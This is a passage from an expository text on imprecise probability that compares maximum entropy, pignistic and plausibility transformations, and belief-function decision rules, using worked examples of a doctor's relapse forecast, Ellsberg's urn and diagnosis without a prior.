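For any forecast q above 1/2, the expected loss falls as p rises, because relapse is the outcome with the smaller penalty. The worst chance in the range is therefore 0.6, and the best forecast against it is also 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.971 bits. A forecast of 1/2 always gives a loss of 1 bit, and a lower forecast can give a larger loss.

| Forecast for relapse | Expected loss if the chance is 0.6 | Expected loss if it is 0.9 | Worst case |
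|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.795 | 0.971 |
| 0.75 | 1.049 | 0.574 | 1.049 |
| 0.9 | 1.420 | 0.469 | 1.420 |

By this standard, the pignistic value of 0.75 is slightly worse than ignoring the data and saying 1/2.

The theorem extends this result to any closed and convex credal set. The maximum-entropy distribution in the set has the smallest worst-case expected logarithmic loss. Someone who knows the true distribution P can do no better than announce P, and then expects to lose H(P). So no forecast can guarantee an expected loss below the highest entropy in the set, and the maximum-entropy forecast guarantees an expected loss no higher than that. For Jaynes's die, its expected loss is 2.33 bits whichever distribution with an average of 4.5 is the true one. The forecaster may announce a distribution outside the credal set, but this never lowers the worst-case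 expected loss any further.

In data compression, the logarithmic loss −log₂ q is the length in bits of the codeword for an outcome with probability q. Logarithmic loss also suits a gambler who repeatedly stakes fractions of their capital. A doctor is neither compressing data nor gambling in this way, so Williamson needs a reason to use logarithmic loss by default, when nobody knows what decisions a belief will have to guide.

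He sets out conditions that a default loss should meet. Full belief in the truth incurs no loss, and the loss grows as belief in the truth falls. The loss depends only on that belief, not on how the remaining belief is divided among the false alternatives or on which list of alternatives the truth appears in. Losses on independent questions add up. Only the logarithmic loss, up to a constant factor, meets all these conditions.

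The argument depends mostly on the last condition, that losses add across independent truths. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to each of two independent truths, and so 1/4 to both together. Logarithmic loss is 1 bit for each and 2 bits for the pair. The squared error (1 − q)² is 0.25 for each but 0.5625 for the pair. Additivity is convenient, but real losses may not add this way, since a second mistake about the same patient can do far more harm than the first.

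In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) use worst-case expected loss to justify all three norms at once, whereas earlier defences used a different kind of loss for each. They don't assume that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. They apply logarithmic loss to every way of dividing up the possibilities, and find that the beliefs with the smallest worst-case loss are probabilities, fit the evidence and maximise a generalised entropy.

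This entropy depends on how much weight each division gets, and Shannon's version counts only the finest division. Landes and Williamson argue for Shannon's version by appealing to *language invariance*, the requirement that adding an unrelated proposition to the vocabulary shouldn't change existing probabilities. They also assume that a degree of belief is a single number, so their argument can't persuade someone who would rather keep the range.

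In his 2024 assessment, Williamson extends the worst-case theorem to a logical language that can describe infinitely many individuals, provided the evidence reduces to finitely many statements without "all" or "some". He calls the resulting theory "mature and promising" and leaves open how far the theorem holds beyond that case.

Grünwald and Dawid are more reserved about what the theorem supports. They neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that worst-case rules have their own problems and that the conflict with Bayesian updating remains.

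### The same range with other losses

Suppose the doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient. Treatment prevents any relapse, but its side effects do 7 units of harm, while a relapse does 10.

| | Expected harm if the chance is 0.6 | Expected harm if it is 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Don't treat | 6 | 9 | 9 |

A doctor who adopts 0.6 because it is the cautious belief expects less harm without treatment and so withholds it. This is the less cautious decision, because it accepts a worst case of 9. A doctor who guards against the worst case directly would treat the patient, and so would one who used 0.75.

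Grünwald and Dawid's general theorem avoids this by using an entropy that depends on the losses in the decision. The *generalised entropy* of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that someone who knows it can achieve. With logarithmic loss, this is Shannon's entropy. In the treatment problem, it is the smaller of 10p and 7, which is highest when p is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, so 0.6 is no longer a maximiser.

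Williamson can reply that a belief has to serve many decisions, most of them unforeseen, so nobody can fit it to one table of harms. That is a fair defence of having a default, but the doctor in this case knows the harms.

Total loss, even when it is logarithmic, also has the problem that it includes loss no forecaster could avoid. The outcome is harder to predict when the chance is 0.6 than when it is 0.9, so a forecaster who knew the chance exactly would still expect to lose 0.971 bits in the first case and 0.469 bits in the second. Grünwald and Dawid say that in many statistical problems it is more natural to look at the excess over what such a forecaster would lose, usually called *regret*. If the doctor announces 0.6 and the chance is 0.9, the regret is 0.795 − 0.469, or about 0.33 bits. Announcing 0.75 keeps the regret below 0.11 bits everywhere in the range.

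The forecast with the smallest worst-case regret has equal regret at both ends:

$$\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{H(0.6)-H(0.9)}{0.9-0.6}\approx 1.673$$

This gives q ≈ 0.761, with a regret of 0.092 bits at each end. If we replace logarithmic loss with squared error, the regret is (p − q)² and the best forecast is exactly 0.75. Minimising worst-case total loss under squared error still gives 0.6. So the choice between 0.6 and something near 0.75 depends less on which penalty we use than on whether we should judge the doctor's forecast on losses that nobody could have avoided. Regret seems the fairer test, and minimising its worst case puts the forecast near the middle of the range.

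### Keeping the range

James Joyce would object to both numbers. He says that imprecise degrees of belief are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Isaac Levi thinks that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even after careful thought. Elga quotes both in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, which argues for the opposite view.

As with the tossed and untossed coins, a single value hides a difference in what is known. If thousands of records put another patient's chance at exactly 0.6, maximum entropy gives both patients 0.6. In *Partial Probability*, Voorbraak (1999) measures uncertainty by upper entropy and ignorance by the gap between an event's highest and lowest probabilities, averaged over events. Both patients have an uncertainty of 0.971 bits, but the gap for relapse is 0 for the patient whose chance is known exactly and 0.3 for the other.

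Voorbraak lets a reasoner add maximum entropy as an assumption when a decision requires one, but the reasoner should list assumptions separately from the evidence. That seems the right way to record the 0.6, because a colleague can then see which part came from the hospital and which from maximum entropy.

Voorbraak also objects to filling in the gaps between allowed distributions with their averages, which Williamson's evidential norm does. In one example, a robot needs to get through one of two doors. One source says that one door is twice as likely to be open as the other, but not which. A second source says that door 1 is more likely to be open than door 2. Together they imply that door 1 is twice as likely to be open as door 2. This conclusion no longer follows if the robot first adds every average of the distributions that the first source allows.

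Ranges are usually criticised for leaving people undecided. Some chances between 0.6 and 0.9 favour treating the patient and others don't. Voorbraak concedes that expected utility leaves many choices open when probabilities are this imprecise, and suggests minimising regret to find acceptable actions. Treating the patient could turn out at most 1 unit worse than not treating, while not treating could turn out up to 2 units worse than treating, so this rule favours treatment. The discussion of the urn of unknown composition covers other decision rules.

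Elga makes a sharper version of the complaint, about sequences of bets. Peter Walley, whom Chandler names alongside Levi as an advocate of sets of probabilities, treated the ends of a range as buying and selling prices. On that reading, the doctor will pay up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient relapses, will sell one for $90 or more, and may refuse to trade at prices in between.

In Elga's argument, applied to the patient, a stranger offers to sell the doctor a ticket for $70 and then, whatever the doctor answers, offers to buy one from the doctor for $80. Accepting both offers earns $10 for certain. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them, because that probability must be above 0.7, below 0.8, or both. Someone with the range may refuse both and miss the certain $10.

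A doctor who knows that both offers are coming can plan to accept them, since accepting both is better than refusing both at every chance in the range. But after the first trade, refusing the second is still permissible given the range, so the doctor also needs a rule about keeping to plans. This is a drawback of keeping the range, but it isn't obviously worse than acting on a precise number that the evidence doesn't support.

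Learning from data is a more serious difficulty. The standard rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to condition every distribution in the set. This rule left the red light uninformative in the sensor example, and it can make hospital records uninformative too. Suppose a doctor starts with no data and expresses this by including every possible prior distribution over the chance of relapse. Some of these priors are so concentrated near 0.01 that 24 relapses among 32 patients hardly change them, and others are just as concentrated near 0.99. The probability that the next patient will relapse therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, and it would after any number of patients.

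Walley's remedy was to limit how much evidence it takes to shift the priors. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, each prior counts as much as a fixed number of imaginary earlier patients, any proportion of whom relapsed. With a weight of two patients, the 24 relapses give a range from 24/34 to 26/34, or about 0.71 to 0.76. The doctor now learns quickly, but the weight of two didn't come from the records. A set of priors has to exclude some priors before anyone can learn from it, so a defender of ranges can't claim to add nothing to the evidence.

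Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, raise a problem for Joyce, who also holds that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth. Measures of closeness for single probabilities are usually *strictly proper*, meaning that people expect their own probability to score better than any other. Logarithmic loss and squared error are examples. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use an impossibility theorem to show that no such measure exists for imprecise beliefs, and conclude that Joyce can't keep both views.

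### The centre of mass

George Masterton accepts Williamson's first two norms and agrees that maximising entropy should settle the rest, but he maximises it over the possible chances instead of the possible outcomes. The maximum-entropy density over chances from 0.6 to 0.9 is uniform, with a mean of 0.75. In general, this method selects the centre of mass of the credal set. Landes and Masterton point out that other writers had already studied this rule.

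They argue that maximum entropy is a poor way to estimate a chance. When the credal set is closed and convex, it picks the uniform distribution if the set contains it, and otherwise the point on the set's edge nearest to the uniform distribution. Someone estimating an unknown chance would usually choose a point in the set's interior. The mathematician Jeff Paris, whom they quote, replies that maximum entropy gives degrees of belief and was never meant to estimate objective probabilities. Williamson can less easily give that reply, because his evidential norm ties belief to chance.

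Landes and Masterton also consider coins from three machines. Machine A's coins have a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, B's between 0.54 and 0.72, and C's between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's rule gives heads a probability of 0.5, and still does if there are fifty machines of type C and one of each other type. The simple centre of mass doesn't depend on the number of machines either. Landes and Masterton therefore take the centre for each machine separately and average these centres over all 52 machines, which gives about 0.75.

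The two rules also respond differently to changes in vocabulary. If the doctor's language includes statements about chances, maximising entropy over those statements gives 0.75 instead of 0.6. The centre of mass gives 0.75 either way, even if the doctor goes on to consider densities over densities. Landes and Masterton call this *chance invariance*. But the centre of mass lacks language invariance, as these calculations for the patient show:

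| Possibilities listed | Maximum entropy | Pignistic | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| relapse; no relapse | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| relapse; partial recovery; full recovery | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| early relapse; late relapse; no relapse | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| relapse or not, each with or without the gene | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.729 |

All the figures are for relapse of any kind, and the pignistic ones assume the doctor can bet on each possibility listed. Adding the unrelated gene changes only the centre of mass, while splitting an outcome can change any of the three. The belief in relapse stays at 0.6 and its plausibility at 0.9 throughout.

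Landes and Masterton call the contest between the two kinds of invariance a draw and find no conclusive argument for either rule, though they expect the centre of mass to suit most cases. The centre of mass also depends on the choice of scale, as in the problem of the cube. Doctors often work with odds, and chances from 0.6 to 0.9 are odds from 1.5 to 9. A density that is flat over the odds gives relapse an average probability of about 0.815, and the hospital's range gives no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

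## Bets on an urn of unknown composition

Maximum entropy and the pignistic formula gave different probabilities for the patient with an uncertain chance of relapse, but they give the same ones for an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people choose bets that conflict with those probabilities. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and a ticket naming its colour pays $100.

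Minimal commitment puts a mass of 1/3 on red and leaves the other 2/3 undivided on {black, yellow}. If k of the balls are black, the chances of the three colours are 1/3, k/90 and (60 − k)/90. Entropy is highest when k is 30, so maximum entropy gives each colour 1/3. So does the pignistic formula, which splits the 2/3 evenly. The table gives the expected value of four tickets under both rules, with the lowest and highest values that the contents of the urn allow:

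| Ticket | Lowest | Either rule | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 |
| red or yellow | $33.33 | $66.67 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Ellsberg asked about two choices between bets. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also commonly prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If both preferences are strict, no single probability distribution fits them. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

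A follower of either rule is indifferent in both choices and might show this pattern by chance. But if the black ticket paid $101, a follower of either rule would choose it over red, whereas someone who really prefers red would probably not switch for an extra dollar.

### What people choose

The pattern is easier to test with two urns. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) describes a version in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and the other holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects choose an urn for a bet that pays 100 euros on black, then choose again for a bet on white. About 60 percent choose the known urn both times. Many repetitions have found the same preference, and Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 39 experimental studies of it in 2015.

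If the subjects were indifferent and tossed a coin for each choice, only 25 percent would pick the known urn twice. Suspicion that the experimenter filled the unknown urn unfairly doesn't explain the pattern either, because an urn short of black balls favors a bet on white. Still, about 40 percent of subjects don't show the pattern.

*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (Denœux and Shenoy, 2019) describes an urn of n balls, of which exactly one is red and the rest are any mixture of five other colours. A player names a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn matches it. Maximum entropy and the pignistic formula both give red a probability of 1/n and each of the other colours (n − 1)/(5n), so red is the best choice only when there are fewer than six balls. With seven balls, both rules make any other colour 20 percent more probable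 than red, but every respondent in some informal experiments described in the paper named red. With eight or more, several respondents preferred another colour.

### Assuming the worst

A cautious bettor can value each ticket by its *lower expected value*. For each set that carries mass, take the worst prize the set allows, then average these prizes using the masses as weights:

$$\underline{E}=\sum_{A} m(A)\,\min_{x\in A} v(x)$$

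where v(x) is what the ticket pays if x is true. These are the lowest values in the table. Red beats black by $33.33 to nothing, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by $66.67 to $33.33, which is exactly the common pattern. The lower expected value is also the smallest expected value that any distribution in the credal set gives. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler justified this way of choosing with axioms about preferences.

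But choosing the bet with the highest lower expected value is too cautious. In the game with one red ball, every other colour has a lower expected value of zero, however many balls the urn holds, so a bettor who followed this rule would name red even if there were a million balls.

A bettor who is free to choose between black and yellow can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin and betting on black for heads and yellow for tails. The chance of winning is then half of k/90 plus half of (60 − k)/90, which is 1/3 for every k. Someone with this choice has no reason to pay more for a red ticket. The coin doesn't help someone who can only buy a black ticket, though, and that was the choice Ellsberg posed.

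*Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) criticises Smets's rule for failing to explain Ellsberg's pattern. This objection isn't decisive, because Smets was saying how a rational person should bet, and people can be irrational. The paper's better objection is that the rule divides probability equally because there is no reason to do otherwise, when the main reason for using belief functions was to avoid this ad hoc step.

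### Why Smets divides equally

Smets wants a probability distribution for betting because of the sure-loss argument, but that argument doesn't determine which distribution to use. His main premise for choosing one is *linearity*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the ball comes from Ellsberg's urn or from an urn with only yellow balls. Before the toss, the bettor averages the masses for the two urns, which gives 1/6 on red, 1/3 on {black, yellow} and 1/2 on yellow. Linearity requires the betting probabilities to be averages too, so red and black must each get half of what they get in Ellsberg's urn.

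In expected utility theory, a ticket's value before the toss is the average of its values after heads and after tails. The betting probabilities must also be averages, or the two ways of calculating the ticket's value would disagree. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must therefore accept linearity.

Every belief function is a weighted average of belief functions that each put all their mass on one set. If the betting rule is linear, we therefore only need to know how to bet when all we know is that the truth lies in a given set. Linearity alone would allow a fixed 60:40 split in favour of black. To get the even split, we must also require that swapping the colours' names makes no difference and that impossible colours get zero probability.

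So expected utility theory supports the averaging, but the equal division inside each set depends on symmetry and on which possibilities the betting frame lists. When chances are only partly known, Smets's *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* recommends a finer betting frame that pairs each possible set of chances with each outcome. If the 61 possible compositions of Ellsberg's urn are equally likely, the average number of black balls is 30, so black again gets a probability of 1/3.

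### Between the worst and the best

In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, work from around 1990, Strat (2013) replaces equal division with a single number. Strat's example is a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10 and one pays $20. The last sector is hidden and could pay any of these amounts. The player must decide whether to pay $6 to spin.

If the hidden sector pays $1, a spin is worth $5.50, and if it pays $20, a spin is worth $7.40. Smets's equal division values the sector at $9 and the spin at $6.30, so you should play. If you assume that the hidden sector follows the same proportions as the visible ones, the spin is worth exactly $6. Strat instead introduces ρ, the probability that you would have been allowed to fill in the hidden sector yourself, with the carnival hawker filling it in otherwise. The value is then

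$$E=\underline{E}+\rho\,(\overline{E}-\underline{E})=5.50+1.90\rho$$

where the bar above E marks the highest value. Playing for $6 is worthwhile only if ρ is above about 0.26, and Strat suggests a ρ of 0 for a wheel whose owner has covered a sector. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, stresses that this keeps the evidence strictly apart from the assumption used to make a choice. The masses describe the wheel, and ρ describes what the player is willing to assume about the hawker.

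For Ellsberg's urn, the black ticket is worth $66.67ρ and the "red or yellow" ticket is worth $33.33 + $66.67ρ. Any ρ below 1/2 gives the common pattern of choices. In the game with one red ball, another colour becomes the better choice when ρ exceeds 1/(n − 1), so a player who names red with seven balls and switches at eight has a ρ between 1/7 and 1/6. Such a player is more believable than one who would stay with red in an urn of a million balls.

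But ρ can't literally be a probability about one fixed urn. A ρ of 0.2 for the black ticket means a probability of 0.2 that all 60 unknown balls are black, and otherwise they are all yellow. For the "red or yellow" ticket, the same ρ means a probability of 0.2 that they are all yellow, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Strat's interpretation makes sense if an opponent can change the contents after seeing the ticket. If the contents are already fixed, ρ is better understood as an attitude to ambiguity.

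Jean-Yves Jaffray's rule treats it that way. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) explains that Jaffray extended the standard axioms of expected utility to belief functions. The extended axioms imply that a bet's value is the mass-weighted average of the values of the sets of prizes it might yield. Smets's rule has this form, with each set valued at the average of its prizes. Jaffray adds a *dominance* axiom, under which one set is at least as good as another if its worst prize is at least as good as the other's worst and its best is at least as good as the other's best, so only the worst and best prizes count. A pessimism index sets the weight between them, and Strat's rule is the case where this index is always 1 − ρ.

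The axiom rules out Smets's formula. Suppose the hawker reveals that the hidden sector pays either $1 or $20. Equal division raises the sector's value from $9 to $10.50, but Jaffray's rule leaves it unchanged because the worst and best prizes are the same as before. Jaffray defends this by arguing that if one set's extremes are at least as good as another's, we can always describe two bets with those prizes so that the first pays at least as much whatever happens. Someone with no information about what will happen should then be willing to take the first.

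*Dempster-Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance* (Wakker, 1999) describes a drawback of ignoring everything between the worst and best outcomes. An urn holds black, yellow and green balls in completely unknown proportions. A ticket on black and a ticket on "black or yellow" both pay $0 at worst and $100 at best, so Jaffray's rule gives them the same value. Yet the second ticket wins whenever the first does, and also wins on yellow. Wakker calls this the most critical feature of the principle, and most people would surely pay more for the second ticket.

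Smets's rule values the second ticket at twice the first, which is more sensible here. But it does so only because it counts colours, and the count changes if someone divides green into light and dark. A bettor has to accept either that a ticket's value can depend on how the colours are listed or that an obviously better ticket can be worth no more.

Denœux and Shenoy relax Jaffray's approach by letting a bettor give a range for ρ. In their example, a bettor with no idea whether a ticket will pay prefers it to a known chance of winning of 0.2 or less, prefers a known chance of 0.3 or more to the ticket, and can't decide in between. The black ticket is then worth two-thirds of that range, or a known chance of between 0.13 and 0.2. Red is better, at 0.33. The common pattern in Ellsberg's two choices follows whenever the top of the bettor's range is below 1/2, so the bettor doesn't need an exact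 ρ.

### Plausibilities as odds

Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, defend another way to get probabilities, the *plausibility transformation*. It scales the plausibilities of the single possibilities so that they add up to 1:

$$P(x)=\frac{\mathrm{pl}(\{x\})}{\sum_y \mathrm{pl}(\{y\})}$$

In Ellsberg's urn, the plausibilities of red, black and yellow are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A bettor who used these probabilities would choose black over red, the opposite of what people usually do. They would also consider $20 a fair price for a red ticket that is worth $33.33 given the known number of red balls. Selling such tickets at $20 would lose an average of $13.33 per ticket.

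The case for the transformation is that it fits Dempster's rule. Combining several belief functions and then converting the result gives the same probabilities as converting each one first and multiplying. In the murder with three suspects, it gives Mary 1/3 before Peter's alibi and 1/2 afterwards, which is the same change that ordinary conditioning produces. This avoids the change of method that cost Smets's judge $3. But the 1/3 it gives Mary before the alibi is lower than the 1/2 the die gave her.

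Cobb and Shenoy acknowledge that repeated bets on Mary at those odds would lose money, and reply that the pignistic probabilities have a similar weakness. These make Mary twice as probable as Peter, and a bettor who bet on that basis would lose over time if the boss always preferred Peter to Paul. The two cases differ, though, because the judge knows the chances of the die but nobody knows the boss's preference.

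In one example, 30 sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven sensors work with probability 0.99, and ten of these report a friend. The other 19 work with probability 0.9, and all but one report a foe. Combining the 30 belief functions by Dempster's rule makes "friend" about ten times as probable as "foe". Converting each report to pignistic probabilities first and then multiplying makes "foe" about eleven times as probable as "friend". The plausibility transformation favours "friend" whether it is applied before or after the reports are combined.

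Smets answers that beliefs should be combined first and converted only when a decision is due, which also gives ten to one for "friend". Cobb and Shenoy object that people keep making decisions while evidence arrives, so combining evidence can't be separated from making decisions. The example gives a good reason to keep the belief functions after the first decision, but someone who does so can still follow Smets's advice. Denœux finds the plausibility transformation suitable for approximating a complicated belief function but knows of no argument for using it to make decisions. The red ticket at $20 is a strong argument against using it that way.

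### From bets back to beliefs

Sometimes we know a person's bets and want to infer their beliefs. *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) describes a case where you have decided to adopt the beliefs of a fully reliable source but know only its pignistic probabilities. Suppose that, for another urn, these are 0.5 for red, 0.3 for black and 0.2 for yellow. As with the mechanic's betting odds, many belief functions fit these probabilities, and you want the least committed one.

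A unit of mass on all three colours uses up only 1/3 of a unit of yellow's betting probability. On a pair that includes yellow it uses 1/2, and on yellow alone it uses a whole unit. So to leave as much as possible uncommitted, we fill the widest set first:

1. Yellow has 0.2 to spend, so the whole frame can carry at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This gives each colour 0.2 and uses up yellow's share.
2. Black has 0.1 left, so {red, black} can carry at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This gives red and black 0.1 each.
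3. Red has 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2 left, which goes on red alone.

In general, if the probabilities are in decreasing order and Aᵢ contains the i most probable possibilities, the masses are

$$m(A_i)=i\,(p_i-p_{i+1}),\qquad p_{n+1}=0$$

Dubois and colleagues prove that this is always the least committed solution by commonality, though not by plausibility. It also has the highest expected cardinality, the average size of the sets that carry mass.

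The sets in the answer are nested, each inside the next. This makes the plausibility of any set of colours equal to the highest plausibility among its members, so the plausibilities of the single colours determine the whole belief function. They are 1 for red, 0.8 for black and 0.6 for yellow. Such a list is a *possibility distribution*, the basic object of possibility theory.

For even bets on Ellsberg's urn, all the differences in the formula are zero except the last, so the mass on the whole frame is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The result is the vacuous belief function, which no longer reflects the known chance of red. Red's belief falls from 1/3 to 0, and its plausibility rises from 1/3 to 1.

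The bets don't contain enough information to prevent this. Cobb and Shenoy list three belief functions that all give 1/3 to each possibility: the vacuous one, one with 1/3 on each possibility, and one with 1/6 on each and 1/2 on the whole frame. The belief function for Ellsberg's urn is a fourth. Even bets alone don't show that a stranger has counted the balls, so minimal commitment is right to leave out a count. But if you know that the source counted the red balls, you should add this as a constraint, fixing both the belief and the plausibility of red at 1/3. The least committed belief function then puts 2/3 on {black, yellow} again.

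Bets by people who dislike ambiguity would reveal more about their beliefs. A bettor who priced every ticket at its lower expected value would offer $33.33 for red, nothing for black or yellow, and $66.67 for "black or yellow". Dividing these prices by $100 gives the bettor's beliefs, so an observer who knew the bettor's rule could recover the whole belief function. Smets's rule hides the bettor's ignorance by design, so an observer using minimal commitment has to guess how much there was.

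*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds on the result about nested sets. It represents any belief function by the possibility distribution that matches its betting probabilities, plus numbers that record how its mass is spread over larger sets. The method then combines sources with operations from possibility theory and converts the result back to a belief function. Unlike the cautious rule, which needs some mass on the whole frame, it also applies to ordinary probability distributions.

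### Specificity and entropy

Possibility distributions also directly link minimal commitment and maximum entropy. One possibility distribution is more *specific* than another if none of its values is higher and at least one is lower. For nested belief functions, all the orderings by commitment reduce to this comparison, so a less specific distribution is less committed.

Dubois and Hüllermeier (2006), in *Comparing Probability Measures Using Possibility Theory*, convert probabilities to possibilities in a different way from the one above. They put the probabilities in decreasing order and give each possibility the sum of its own probability and all those after it:

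$$\pi_i=p_i+p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n$$

Adding each probability to all the smaller ones turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, whereas working back from bets gave 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The sums preserve as much information as possible, since they give the most specific possibility distribution that keeps the order of the probabilities and never gives a set a possibility below its probability. The method for bets is meant to do the opposite and preserve as little information as the odds allow.

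They prove that if each of one distribution's sums is at least as high as the corresponding sum of another, its entropy is also at least as high, and strictly higher if any sum is higher. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have sums of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.49 bits. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have sums of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.30 bits. The proof goes from the distribution with higher sums to the other in steps, each of which makes the distribution more peaked and lowers its entropy.

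The theorem also covers many other measures of spread, such as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. All these measures agree whenever the sums rank two distributions, but they can disagree otherwise. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have sums of 1, 0.5 and 0, while 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 have sums of 1, 0.3 and 0.15, so neither distribution is more specific than the other. The second has higher entropy (1.18 bits against 1), but the first is more spread out when measured by one minus the sum of the squared probabilities (0.5 against 0.465).

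The link also holds for beliefs inferred from bets, although Dubois and Hüllermeier use the other transformation. Write rᵢ for the possibilities that come from the bets, which are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the example. The definitions give

$$\pi_i=\frac{r_i}{i}+\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)\pi_{i+1},\qquad \pi_{n+1}=0$$

If we add from the last possibility to the first, raising any rᵢ never lowers the sums. So if the belief function inferred from one person's odds is less committed than the one inferred from another's, the first person's odds have higher entropy. But higher entropy doesn't guarantee a less committed belief function. Odds of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have higher entropy than odds of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, but their possibilities are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 against 1, 1 and 0.3. The first list is lower in second place and higher in third, so neither belief function is less committed than the other.

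## Classification with missing labels and no prior

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B. A rash appears in 80% of people with A and 40% of people with B, and this patient has the rash. Calculating the probability of A with Bayes's theorem requires a *prior*, the probability of A before anyone looks for the rash, but nobody knows how common the two diseases are. Maximum entropy assigns each disease a prior of 1/2. Bayes's theorem then gives A a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.667.

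Smets's *generalised Bayesian theorem* can start from the vacuous belief function, with all the mass on "A or B". As Smets states it, the plausibility of any set S of diseases after an observation x is

$$\mathrm{pl}(S\mid x)=1-\prod_{\theta\in S}\bigl(1-\mathrm{pl}(x\mid\theta)\bigr)$$

where pl(x | θ) is the plausibility of x under disease θ, here just 0.8 or 0.4. This gives A a plausibility of 0.8, B 0.4 and "A or B" 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

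The masses behind these numbers come from two steps used earlier for unreliable witnesses. The 80% figure is a conditional belief about people with A, and its least committed extension implies nothing about people with B. Once the rash appears, this extension puts 0.8 on "A or B" and 0.2 on B, because a fifth of people with A would have had no rash. Likewise, the 40% figure puts 0.4 on "A or B" and 0.6 on A. Multiplying the masses by Dempster's rule gives 0.48 to A, 0.08 to B, 0.32 to "A or B" and 0.12 to the empty set. The pignistic probability of A is (0.48 + 0.16)/0.88, or about 0.727.

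If a prior is available, Smets combines it with this result by Dempster's rule and gets the same answer as Bayes's theorem. A doctor who knows that the diseases are equally common assigns A a probability of 0.667, while a doctor with no prior assigns it 0.727. The doctor who knows less bets more confidently, which seems odd. Bayes's theorem would give 0.727 only with a prior of 0.571 for A. If the patient had no rash, Smets's answer for A would be 0.206, which corresponds to a prior of 0.438. Smets's theorem therefore has the same effect as using Bayes's theorem with a prior that favours whichever disease fits the observation better.

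This also exposes the doctor to the same sure loss as the judge in the murder case. Before the examination, the joint pignistic probabilities of disease and rash are the same as under a uniform prior, so the doctor would price a bet on A at 0.667 if the bet is cancelled when there is no rash. After seeing the rash, the doctor would price a bet on A at 0.727.

### Beliefs from likelihoods alone

Denœux (2014), in *Likelihood-based belief function*, uses three requirements to derive a different answer. First, the result must satisfy the *likelihood principle*, so it can depend only on the relative sizes of the likelihoods, here 0.8 and 0.4. Second, combining it with a prior by Dempster's rule must give the same result as Bayes's theorem. Third, it must be the least committed belief function, in the commonality ordering, that meets the first two requirements.

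When Dempster's rule combines a belief function with a prior, each disease's probability is proportional to its prior times its plausibility. For the result to agree with Bayes' rule, the plausibilities of A and B must be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4. The highest values with this ratio are 1 and 0.5. The commonality of "A or B" can't be higher than B's plausibility, since any mass on "A or B" also counts towards that plausibility. Putting 0.5 on "A or B" and 0.5 on A reaches all these limits. In general, a possibility's plausibility is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood, and the sets that carry mass are nested.

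| Method | Belief in A | Plausibility of A | Betting probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes with a uniform prior | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Generalised Bayesian theorem, rescaled | 0.545 | 0.909 | 0.727 |
| Likelihood-based belief function | 0.500 | 1 | 0.750 |

Denœux's belief function is less committed than Smets's when the two are compared by plausibility, commonality or specialisation. It still gives the most confident bet on A, so choosing a less committed belief function doesn't always lead to a more cautious bet.

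Under the likelihood principle, an irrelevant coin toss should not change the answer. Suppose the doctor also tosses a fair coin and records "rash and heads". Both likelihoods halve, to 0.4 and 0.2. The uniform-prior and likelihood-based answers stay the same, but Smets's falls from 0.727 to 0.692. If the doctor saw only the coin, Smets's theorem would give a belief of 1/3 in each disease after rescaling, although the doctor had learned nothing about the patient.

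Smets could reply that the theorem treats the figures for A and B as distinct pieces of evidence, whereas here both describe the same coin. That reply is fair for the coin, but any extra detail in the description of a rash also lowers both likelihoods. As they shrink in the same proportion, Smets's answer approaches 0.667, the uniform-prior answer it was meant to avoid.

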